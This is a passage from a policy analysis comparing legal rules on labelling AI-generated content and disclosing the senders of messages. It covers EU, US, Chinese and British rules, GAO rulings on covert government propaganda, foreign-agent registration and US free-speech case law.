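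No fine under Article 50 appears to have been announced in its first four months, which is unsurprising because the law is new and its marking rules took full effect only this week. The best available sign of compliance so far is participation in the code. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Several public bodies have signed the part on visible labels, including the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Signing shows only an intention to comply, and the companies and agencies that volunteer are not the senders most likely to hide a deepfake's origin.

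### Naming the sponsor of political advertising

Unlike Article 50, the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising requires each advert to name its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. Most of the regulation has applied since 10 October 2025. Each advert must also state that it is a political advert, identify the election, referendum or legislative process it concerns, and disclose whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. A longer transparency notice must give further details, including how much the sponsor spent and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU.

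The regulation applies to any medium, whether or not AI is used. A party that sends a million text messages written by volunteers has to identify itself just as if a language model had written them. The regulation also covers campaigning that a party does in-house, without an agency. It excludes political opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

Under the rules on targeting, if a sponsor uses personal data to decide who sees an online advert, the accompanying information must include whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it, but need not include whether an AI system wrote it. An AI-generated video in a political advert may therefore need two labels, one identifying the sponsor under Regulation 2024/900 and one disclosing the use of AI under Article 50.

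This division makes sense because a sponsor's name, unlike an AI label, can reveal a motive. But Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU before the regulation took full effect, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. That removed many adverts that would have named their sponsor, and some of the persuasion may have moved to ordinary posts and influencers, where a hidden sponsor is harder to find.

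### California's bot law and other state rules on chatbots

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI systems to identify themselves, though telephone rules cover calls that use artificial voices. California's Senate Bill 1001, an early state law on the subject, took effect in July 2019. It applies to bots, meaning online accounts whose posts or actions are all or substantially all automated.

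The law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user is also trying to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. The law therefore does not require every bot to disclose what it is, and anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

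A prosecutor would therefore have to prove a good deal about the operator's intent. A campaign that secretly runs bots could argue that it never meant to deceive anyone about the content, because everything the bots posted was true. The law would probably not have covered the Zurich accounts, both because they were not trying to sell anything or influence an election and because human review made them less than fully automated. Even an operator who complied would have to disclose only that the account was a bot, and could leave out which campaign ran it.

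SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement relies mainly on California's general law against unfair business practices. The state's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under the statute in its first six years. This could mean that companies comply, but the law is also hard to enforce because investigators first have to discover that an account is automated and find out who runs it, and operators who break the law conceal both.

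More recent state laws mostly avoid the problem of intent. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if it could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human. Utah requires many businesses to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI, and to volunteer the information in certain high-risk conversations. New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and California has passed its own disclosure law for companion chatbots. Regulators should find these rules easier to apply, because they can test a chatbot without working out what its operator intended. But the laws protect people using a commercial service and do little for someone reading a stranger's comments on a forum.

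### American rules for generated content

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to AI-generated images, video and audio, not to conversations. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users must place a hidden disclosure in the files they generate, giving the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

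The company must offer users a visible label, but someone making a deceptive video can decline it. The 2025 amendment partly addresses this by requiring large platforms, from 2027, to look for provenance data and show it to their users. The law does not cover text. The detector it requires must not reveal personal information about the user, so a viewer can learn which company's system made a video but not who made it.

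The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill introduced by Brian Schatz, would require providers to embed both a visible label and a machine-readable disclosure in covered content. Platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users, or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue, would have to identify such content to users and preserve the disclosure when people share it. Under Article 50, by contrast, a deployer adds the visible label and the platform has no duty to keep it.

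The bill defines "covered AI-generated content" as digital content that a generative AI system has created or substantially modified, in a way that materially affects its meaning, and that a reasonable person would believe was not made with such a system. "Digital content" means images, video, audio or a combination of these, so the bill would not require a label on AI-written emails, posts or text messages. For text, a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology would only develop recommendations on how to detect AI-generated text and record where it came from.

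The bill also requires a notice on chatbots, but read literally, this requirement would not cover a bot that can produce only text. The bill defines a chatbot as a kind of "generative artificial intelligence system", and defines that term as a system that creates or modifies digital content, which does not include text. Senators probably did not intend this gap, since the definition of a chatbot mentions textual conversation. The bill even includes systems that publicly post text through a direct connection to a website, which sounds like a social media bot. A small amendment could fix the problem, but as drafted, the operator of a text-only bot could argue that the notice is not required.

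The machine-readable disclosure would identify the AI system, its version and the time of creation or modification. The bill says it need not include the user's personally identifiable information. The disclosure would identify the tool more precisely than Article 50 requires, but not the sender, sponsor or purpose. Platforms would have to let users add further provenance information, though users who wanted to hide that information would leave it out.

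The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the labelling duties. Separate provisions prohibit people from knowingly falsifying disclosures, selling tools designed to remove them or, for financial benefit, distributing covered content without them. The US attorney general could seek up to $2,500 for each act or $25,000 for each violation, and courts could triple the award for repeat offenders. States could sue as well, and so could AI providers and platforms harmed by a violation, but the bill gives no such right to the person whom a fake deceives. The prohibitions would not apply to lawfully authorised intelligence, investigative or protective work by federal, state or local governments, or by their contractors. (Another bill, the REAL Act, deals with AI content that federal officials publish.)

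The bill would also require large platforms to make a good-faith effort to combat the liar's dividend, using strategies that the Federal Trade Commission recommends. The working group would advise on how to stop people from falsely labelling genuine content as AI-generated. Article 50 has no comparable requirement.

### China's labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. They cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. If a provider's service generates material that could confuse or mislead the public, including text that imitates a human writer, the provider must add an explicit label that people can see or hear. Providers must also put an implicit label in a file's metadata, stating that AI made the content and giving the provider's name or code and a reference number.

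China's rules require platforms to check whether content is AI-generated and to tell readers what they find. If a platform finds an implicit label, it must say that the content is AI-generated. If there is no implicit label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must describe the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it, and no one may maliciously remove or forge labels.

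Under the European rules, by contrast, an unlabelled post gets a label only if the deployer adds one or the platform chooses to. The Chinese approach should catch more senders who ignore the law, but it depends on platforms recognising AI text, and a false "suspected" notice can discredit something a person wrote.

China's rules let users ask a provider for content without an explicit label. The provider may supply it after making the user's responsibilities clear in an agreement, and must keep records, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. Chinese online services also generally have to verify their users' identities. The authorities may therefore be able to trace a message to its sender even when a reader sees only "AI-generated" or no label at all. This makes the rules much better suited to holding citizens accountable to the government than the reverse.

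### How the rules compare

None of these laws requires a sender to explain what a message is meant to make the reader believe or do. Regulation 2024/900 comes closest, because an advert that names its sponsor and the election it concerns usually makes its purpose fairly clear. The AI laws mostly require disclosure that AI was used, and many of them do not cover ordinary text.

| Law or bill | Who must label or disclose | Media covered | Facts disclosed | Treatment of ordinary text messages |
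|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice of interaction | Provider | Direct conversations with an AI, written or spoken | Tool; for agents, also the person represented, according to non-binding guidelines | Notice if an AI system converses directly; none if a person reviews and sends the text |
| EU AI Act, machine-readable mark | Provider | Text, images, audio and video | Tool | Under the code, a watermark above 200 tokens; the recipient may have no access to a detector |
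| EU AI Act, visible label | Deployer | Deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest | Tool | No label on private correspondence |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsors, advertising services and publishers | Political advertising in any medium | Sponsor, the vote or legislation concerned, and targeting | Covered if the message is political advertising, whoever or whatever wrote it |
| California SB 1001 | Person using a bot | Automated online accounts | Tool | Covered only if the bot operates online and deceives people to make a sale or influence a vote |
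| State chatbot laws | Usually the business operating the chatbot | Conversations with certain chatbots | Tool | Covered only when the chatbot itself is conversing |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers; large platforms from 2027 | Images, audio and video | Tool, including the company that provides it | Not covered |
| AI Labeling Act of 2026 (proposed) | AI providers, large platforms and chatbot operators | Images, audio and video, plus a chatbot notice | Tool, including its version | Not covered, except perhaps in a chatbot conversation |
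| China's labelling measures | AI providers, platforms and users who publish | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Tool; the provider's name or code in metadata | AI services must label text that could mislead the public; users must declare it when they publish it |

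## Rules for messages sent by governments

The main American rule on government messages requires agencies to disclose who sent a message, whereas most AI laws require disclosure that AI was used. Almost every year since 1951, Congress has included a clause in its spending laws that forbids agencies to use federal money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" without congressional authorisation. The clause applies equally whether an agency's staff, a hired actor or a chatbot produces the message.

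Congress has never defined propaganda. The congressman who introduced the wording said only that members could easily tell it from education. Interpreting the term fell to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that rules on whether agencies have spent money lawfully. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by the American nonprofit Protect Democracy, lists the three kinds of material that GAO treats as illegal: purely partisan material, self-aggrandisement (publicity that glorifies an agency or an official) and covert propaganda. Unlike the first two, which depend on what a message says, covert propaganda depends on whether the audience can tell that the agency is behind it.

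### Telling the conduit is not enough

In 2004, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, sent television stations ready-made news reports about changes to the programme, with scripted introductions for the stations' own presenters to read. The agency identified the government as the source on the packaging that stations received, but not in the reports that viewers saw. GAO ruled that this was covert propaganda, because the reports were aimed at viewers and the stations only passed them on. It had reached the same conclusion in 1986 about editorials that the Small Business Administration wrote for newspapers to print as their own.

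Congress then added an explicit labelling duty in a 2005 spending law, and later laws have repeated its wording. An agency that makes a prepackaged news story for American audiences must now state in the story's text or audio, not just on the packaging, that it prepared or funded the story.

A government can also send its messages through a person with opinions of his own. The Department of Education paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to talk regularly about the No Child Left Behind Act, the Bush administration's school reform. He did so more than a hundred times on radio and television. GAO's *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) found covert propaganda because the department had not made sure that his audiences learned of its role. Williams apparently believed in the law, but this made no difference to the ruling, and his listeners would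 still have wanted to know who was paying him.

### The Thunderclap decision

GAO first applied the test to social media in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects and was campaigning online for it. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) examined two parts of the campaign in which members of the public posted messages the EPA had written.

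The first used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message at the same moment from the accounts of everyone who had signed up. EPA set up a page under its own name and logo, wrote the message and asked for 500 supporters. On 29 September 2014, Thunderclap posted the message on 980 accounts. The message began, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it". Thunderclap estimated from the supporters' numbers of friends and followers that the message could have reached 1.8 million people, though nobody knows how many saw it.

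The 980 supporters knew that EPA had written the message. GAO treated them as conduits because EPA had written the message for their friends and followers, who would have thought someone they knew was expressing a personal view. EPA replied that the post mentioned the agency and linked to its website. GAO did not accept that this identified the author. The message referred to EPA in the third person, as a supporter would, and people often link to an official page to back up their own opinions.

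Thunderclap allowed 117 characters, and EPA's message used 113, which left little room for a label. But EPA had chosen both the service and the wording, and it could have written a shorter message.

In the other part of the campaign, called #DitchtheMyth, EPA's website offered ready-written tweets that answered claims by the rule's opponents. Clicking on one opened a Twitter window with the text filled in, ending with the name of an EPA account, "@EPAWater". GAO decided that readers could tell from this where the tweet came from, and found no violation. The account name therefore made the difference between a lawful message and an unlawful one. It is less clear that the name made as much difference to readers, because Twitter users also add an account's name to address it or get its attention, and GAO cited no evidence of how readers had understood the tweets.

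The table lists the main rulings that the 2015 decision discusses.

| Case and year of ruling | Who passed the message on | What the final audience saw | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration editorials, 1986 | Newspapers | A newspaper's opinion | Covert propaganda |
| Medicare news videos, 2004 | Television stations | A news report | Covert propaganda |
| Armstrong Williams, 2005 | A paid commentator | A commentator's opinion | Covert propaganda |
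| Defense Department outreach, 2009 | Retired officers working as media analysts | An analyst's opinion | No violation, because the department had not engaged them to deliver its message |
| Health policy articles, 2010 | A government contractor | An expert's opinion | No violation, because the opinions were not part of his contract |
| Thunderclap, 2015 | 980 social media users | A friend's opinion | Covert propaganda |
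| #DitchtheMyth, 2015 | Twitter users | A tweet ending in EPA's account name | No violation |

Audiences in the 2009 and 2010 cases knew no more about the government's role than viewers of the Medicare videos did. GAO cleared the agencies because they had not written or paid for the words. The Defense Department had given the retired officers talking points, meetings and travel, hoping they would defend its war policies on air. An agency that wants unlabelled support can therefore do the same for friendly influencers today, as long as it lets them write their own scripts.

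### Objections to GAO's test

EPA never accepted the ruling. In its formal reply, EPA (2016) argued that the supporters were not conduits, because each of them had read the draft, could change everything except the link, and had chosen to post it. EPA saw no real difference between these supporters and the retired officers, whom the Defense Department had also tried to influence openly and without payment. EPA also argued that it had spent public money only on a page that carried its own name.

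EPA's argument about the officers had some merit, since both audiences were equally uninformed. But the officers chose their own words, while EPA wrote a first-person statement for strangers to sign. EPA also did not say how many of the 980 people had changed the statement.

The dispute is partly about whether people who adopt a message become its source. The EU's AI Act exempts text from AI labelling if a publisher has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. GAO takes the opposite view of government messages, holding that an agency must identify itself even if a supporter sincerely agrees with the message. This seems right for a rule about sponsors. Readers may want to know that the government organised 980 endorsements, even if every one was sincere, because the endorsements would otherwise appear independent.

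*The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"* (Bauer, 2026) describes a broader objection, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel raised in 2004. The office agreed that the clause covers self-aggrandising and purely partisan material, but held that a message that hides its source is propaganda only if it also advocates a viewpoint. On this reading, the Medicare videos were lawful if they only gave information. The office's opinions guide executive agencies, and in 2005 it told them to follow its view rather than GAO's.

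The exemption would probably not have covered the Thunderclap message, which was advocacy and contained almost no information. But it would cover many subtler messages, since an agency can persuade people by choosing which true facts to present. The agency's own lawyers would also decide, at least at first, whether the agency is informing or persuading.

Other critics think that GAO pays too little attention to content. It cleared #DitchtheMyth without checking whether EPA's claims were true, and it would have cleared a false statement as long as the statement carried the agency's name. Some legal scholars would therefore have GAO also consider whether a message is deceptive or crudely emotional. That would catch more harmful messages, but it would require Congress's auditor to judge the truth of political arguments, such as those about wetlands. GAO doesn't have to do this when it only checks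 whether a message names its author.

Weak enforcement is probably the most serious problem. GAO usually investigates when a member of Congress asks, and the request is often partisan. A Republican senator who opposed the water rule asked for the EPA ruling, which came more than 14 months after the Thunderclap post.

An agency that breaks the clause also breaks the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending money that Congress has not provided. Officials who do so knowingly face fines of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison, according to Protect Democracy, and agencies must discipline those responsible. But GAO cannot prosecute or discipline anyone. Nine months after the ruling, EPA told GAO that no violation had occurred and that it had therefore disciplined no one.

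A GAO finding can still embarrass an agency, and opponents of the water rule used this one against EPA. But embarrassment influences only an administration that cares what GAO thinks. In a separate dispute over withheld funds, Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House had repeatedly disregarded GAO's findings.

### Government messages that name their sender

In September 2026, the Trump administration began showing television adverts that praised the president and ended with the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". In one, a choir sang "love me" over pictures of him. Another reused a 2024 campaign advert with few changes. *Trump's taxpayer-funded propaganda ads violate multiple federal laws* (2026), a complaint by the watchdog group CREW, said the adverts had aired more than 2,000 times in their first week.

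The White House's taxpayer-funded adverts named their source, so they were not covert propaganda. Bauer, a former White House counsel, argued that the "love me" advert was still illegal because it was self-aggrandising. The White House described the adverts as public service announcements like those of earlier presidents. Gore, Farley and Robertson (2026), in *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads*, reported that some legal experts saw them as political messages intended to influence the November midterm elections.

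The label was true but did not name the agency that had paid. Reporters later traced the money to Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had given the department that money for immigration enforcement.

Opponents acted much faster than they had over Thunderclap. By 1 October, two House Democrats had asked GAO to investigate, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin, Rep. Whitesides Demand Watchdog Probes* (2026). Two lawsuits followed, and on 11 October New York federal judge Jennifer Rochon ordered the government to cancel any remaining adverts, as ABC News' *Judge orders the Trump administration to cancel taxpayer-funded promotional TV ads* (2026) reported. An accurate label probably helped, because nobody had to prove who was behind the adverts. But a $20 million television campaign just before an election would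 have attracted attention even without a label.

The government said its campaign was due to end that day. According to Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026), two of the adverts aired hundreds of times after the deadline, and the Justice Department apologised, saying the Department of Homeland Security had learned of the order late. On 28 October a second judge, Loren AliKhan in Washington, temporarily blocked five adverts and found that the Democratic National Committee would probably win one of its claims. Two days later Rochon ordered the removal of three online videos, writing that they directly asked voters to support one party.

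Both judges refused to order a longer ban after the election. AliKhan wrote that the midterms had "come and gone" (Swenson and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*). Accounts of her ruling conflict on whether she still thought the spending was probably illegal. Henderson (2026), in *Taxpayer Funded Ads*, says she did, while Public Trust Tracker says she found that the Democrats had not shown they were likely to win. Neither judge has given a final ruling on whether the adverts were lawful.

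GAO has recently been asked to rule on other openly sent messages. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the housing department's website blamed the "Radical Left", and Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) did the same over a video in which the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, blamed Democrats for the shutdown. Her department had reportedly told airports to show the video, and many refused because they thought it partisan. They could refuse because they knew what they were being asked to show, so telling the conduit has a benefit even if it does not satisfy GAO.

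GAO does not appear to have published a ruling on any of these requests by early December 2026. Its precedents suggest it will be lenient. GAO (2019) cleared an EPA tweet that mocked one party's failure to block an appointment, because the appointment was official business. The most recent example of covert propaganda in Protect Democracy's guide is the Thunderclap message.

### Official images made with AI

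A government can also mislead people about events in a message that correctly names it as the sender. On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House then posted a version of the photograph, apparently altered with AI, that showed her sobbing, and did not disclose the change. A White House spokesman responded to the criticism by writing that "the memes will continue".

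The ban on covert propaganda did not help here, because everyone could see who had posted the picture. Readers were not told that someone had manipulated it. If the EU's AI Act had applied to the White House, the White House would probably have had to label the picture as a deepfake. No general American law required this. Readers could discover the alteration because Noem had already published the original, but most official photographs have no public original to compare them with.

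The government can make such material routinely. An inventory of AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security released in January 2026 lists Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly among the department's tools for producing public material, with between 100 and 1,000 licences. A public inventory is useful to auditors and journalists, but someone watching one of the department's videos cannot use it to find out whether the scene took place.

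### The REAL Act

The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives known as the REAL Act or H.R. 6571, would forbid federal officials to publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated content without a disclaimer. The rule would apply to the president and vice president as well as to agencies. The disclaimer would have to be prominent and in plain language, state that generative AI had created or manipulated the content, and briefly explain how, including the technology or method used.

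The bill's disclaimer would be more informative than the label "AI", which suffices in Europe. On the Levy Armstrong photograph, it would have had to explain that someone had used AI to alter a real picture. It might not have had to say that the tears were false, because the bill requires an explanation of how an official changed the content but does not mention why the official changed it or what the original showed.

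The most important exception would let officials leave a routine draft or document unlabelled if they wrote it with AI to save time and agency staff reviewed it before publication. The bill limits this exception to text, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill asks agencies to label AI-generated content* describes it as covering any content that staff have reviewed. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), also says that AI images and videos would need a label. Staff review would therefore not have exempted the altered photograph from labelling.

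Most official text goes through some kind of review, so readers would rarely see a disclaimer on a press release or a letter. The bill does not define review, so an official could argue that a quick read was enough, though a quick read would not satisfy the European Commission.

The bill would not require a disclaimer for minor edits that leave the meaning unchanged, such as cropping or adjusting brightness. It would also exempt communications that officials do not intend for public release and posts on a personal account that are unrelated to official duties. A president who used a personal account to post an AI video about government policy would still have to label it. However, the bill does not settle where official duties end. In October 2025 Trump posted an AI video on his own platform, Truth Social, in which he flew a fighter jet and dumped sludge on protesters, and his lawyers could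 call that private political speech.

Content created "for any classified purpose" would also be exempt. The agency would have to keep a summary that complied with the labelling rules and attach it to any unclassified publication of the content. Because the exemption depends on the content's purpose, it could cover a fake video that an agency made for a secret operation, even if the agency intended thousands of people to see it.

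The definition of generative AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that create or modify content "non-deterministically", meaning that the same instruction can produce different results. Engineers can set many image generators to produce the same result every time, and an agency might argue that the bill doesn't cover such a system. The bill also wouldn't require a disclaimer if an official painted in the tears by hand.

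Agencies, the president and the vice president would have to publish a yearly audit of their own compliance. If they or the head of GAO found a violation, the office responsible would have to withdraw the content as far as possible, admit the violation and explain how it happened. It would also have to send any corrected version to the original audience where possible. This would help a deceived reader more than anything in Article 50, which relies on fines that the reader may never hear about.

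The penalties are mild. An office that broke the rules would first have to submit a plan to correct the problem. If it failed to do so or broke the rules again, GAO would review its procedures and order changes. Officials could face discipline and contractors could lose their contracts, but there would be no fines, and nobody could discipline the president. GAO's power to order changes might not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove, may not exercise executive power.

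The bill's labelling duty could also begin before there are rules on what the labels should look like. The duty would start 90 days after enactment, but the White House budget office would have 180 days to issue the rules.

Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 December 2025. The House referred it to a committee, where it appears to have stayed. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

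### British policy on AI in government communications

The United Kingdom relies on internal policy instead of a statute. The Government Communication Service, the professional body for civil servants who work in communications, has a policy on generative AI that forbids misleading content. Its members may not use AI to alter existing material in a way that replaces its original meaning, and a human must oversee what they send to the public. Under general government guidance, departments should also identify automated replies, such as those from a chatbot.

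The ban on changing the meaning of existing material would have ruled out the Levy Armstrong picture, with or without a label. That is stricter than the REAL Act, under which officials could publish almost any fake if they labelled it properly. But the British rule is only a policy, so the government can rewrite it without asking Parliament, and a member of the public who finds a breach can do little except complain.

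The AI policy also does not cover hidden sponsorship. In the 2010s, a Home Office counter-extremism unit used a communications company to produce campaigns that appeared to come from independent groups. One campaign, Help for Syria, delivered leaflets to hundreds of thousands of homes without disclosing the government's involvement. In the United States, GAO would probably have called this covert propaganda.

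### Foreign governments and their American agents

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which Congress passed out of concern about Nazi propaganda, applies to people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government, party or other foreign client. Unless an exemption applies, they must register with the Justice Department. They must also label informational material that they send out for the client if it is meant for two or more people. The label has to be conspicuous and state that the agent is distributing the material on behalf of the client, and that more information is on file with the department. The agent must give the department a copy within 48 hours. (The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the labelling duty in *Meese v. Keene* in 1987.)

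This label discloses both the sender and the sponsor, so a reader who has never heard of a particular public relations firm can see that it is working for a foreign ministry. The public file can also show how much the ministry is paying and what it asked the firm to do, which is about as close as American law comes to requiring disclosure of intent.

However, the Act applies to agents who work inside the United States. A ministry that posts to American readers from its own capital does not have to register. Agents who want to hide their client also have a reason not to register. In September 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending almost $10 million to a company in Tennessee that published videos by popular American commentators. The commentators said that they had not known where the money came from, in which case they could not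 have told their viewers.

Criminal prosecution of a company that secretly pays influencers has become less likely since prosecutors brought the RT case. In February 2025, the US attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The Justice Department can still use civil enforcement.

AI systems are also a new kind of conduit for government messages. In 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X registered as an agent working for Israel. Its filing described plans for websites and other content that would affect how chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions. Even if the firm labels each website as the Act requires, the label will not appear in a chatbot's answer unless the chatbot repeats it. On GAO's reasoning, a label that reached only the chatbot would not be enough, because the people reading its answers are the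 real audience. The Act has no clear rule for this, because it requires a label on the material that an agent distributes, and the chatbot's answer is a different text written by another company's system.

### Covert operations abroad

None of these rules applies when the US government secretly tries to influence people in other countries. The spending clause covers only propaganda "within the United States". The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who work for foreign clients, not those who work for an American agency. The REAL Act would exempt content with a classified purpose. The EU's AI Act, which might otherwise protect a European audience, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

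American law allows the government to conceal its role in some activities abroad. It defines a covert action as an activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends its role not to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. A sender label would reveal that role. The president must instead approve the action in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, so a few legislators, but not the audience, learn who the sender is. The same law forbids covert actions meant to influence public opinion in the United States. Military deception and information operations mostly fall under separate rules, which also rely on reports to Congress.

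These operations can do serious harm. Reuters revealed in 2024 that during the Covid-19 pandemic the US military used hundreds of fake social media accounts, many posing as Filipinos, to discourage people in the Philippines from trusting a Chinese vaccine. The campaign did not need generative AI, but the Pentagon has been interested in using it. Public Citizen's *U.S. Government Should Reject Deepfakes in Foreign Affairs*, a summary of the campaign group's letter to the Biden administration, quotes a request for a contractor to supply "a next generation of 'deep fake'" technology for influence operations. The group wanted the United States to give up such programmes and seek an international agreement against them.

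An agreement would be hard to verify, because each government would have to detect the others' unlabelled messages and prove who had sent them. It is also hard to restrict messages to foreign audiences online. A post written for readers in Manila can reach their relatives in California within minutes, and the spending clause gives those relatives little protection if the agency did not intend it for them.

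## Objections from free speech and anonymity

People sometimes need to criticise a government, an employer or most of their neighbours anonymously, and a rule that every message must name its sender would prevent this. This objection applies to labels that identify a sender or sponsor. A second objection, that the state is writing part of someone else's message, applies even to a label that reads only "AI". Both have been argued most fully in American courts, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make people say as well as what it can forbid.

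### Unsigned leaflets

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written urging people at a public meeting in Ohio to vote against a school tax. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required election literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible, and fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law violated the First Amendment.

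Ohio defended its law by arguing that a name helps readers judge a message and deters senders from lying, the same arguments people now make for source attribution. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the name of an unknown private citizen tells readers very little. Ohio also already had a law against false campaign statements, and the naming rule applied even to people whose leaflets were true. Authors might stay anonymous because they fear losing their job, being shunned or drawing the attention of officials. These fears were realistic. Members of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became known, and in 1958 the Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the group's membership list.

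Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity mostly makes wrongdoing easier and that almost every state had a law like Ohio's. Stevens's first reply is also much weaker when applied to the senders who most worry supporters of labelling, because, unlike the name "Margaret McIntyre", the name of a ministry or an oil company would mean something to a stranger.

The Court has treated organised spending differently. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld a federal rule requiring groups to identify themselves in television and radio election adverts. Groups can seek an exemption if they show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. A requirement to name the sponsor of a paid campaign advert is therefore fairly secure in American law, unlike a requirement that individuals sign their own leaflets.

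An AI-identity label would not have exposed McIntyre, but it could affect anonymous writers who use a language model to disguise their style. A whistleblower who did this to avoid being recognised by colleagues would have to label her message as AI-generated, which many readers take as a reason to distrust it.

### When the state can require a statement

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. A state can require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

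A notice that a shop's customer service agent is a chatbot should usually pass this test. But *Zauderer* concerned commercial advertising, and the Court has been stricter elsewhere. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The figures were factual, but reciting them at the start of an appeal could end the conversation. The Court suggested in a footnote that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. An AI-identity label resembles that disclosure because it is short and states what kind of speaker the listener is dealing with.

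*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) further limited the government's power to compel notices. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover this notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court also ruled for unlicensed centres, which had to disclose that they had no medical licence. Although this was a plain fact about the centres themselves, the state had not shown that anyone was being misled, and the notice was too burdensome, since even a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

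These cases leave two questions about AI labels. The first is how much room the label takes up, which can be measured. The second is whether the label is neutral, which people dispute because a true statement can still imply an insult.

The US Supreme Court considered a label that sounded like an insult in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The law on foreign agents classed them as "political propaganda", and Keene had polling evidence that showing films with that description could lose him votes. The Court upheld the term by five votes to three because Congress had defined it neutrally, the law did not stop anyone from showing the films, and Keene could explain the term to his audience. The three dissenters thought that a definition buried in a statute could not undo the damage done by the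 word's ordinary meaning.

The ruling helps supporters of labelling less than it may seem to, because the film's label did not have to include the words "political propaganda". Those words appeared only in the statute, so the Court did not decide whether a government could require an insulting description on the film itself. Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995. The label "AI-generated" sounds much more neutral than "political propaganda", though a writer who has only used a model to tidy a draft might reasonably call it misleading.

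### Kohls v. Bonta and the size of the label

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk shared the video, and his post received more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. In September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

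One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. It allowed parody only with a label stating that the material had been manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. On Kohls's video, the label would have covered the whole picture.

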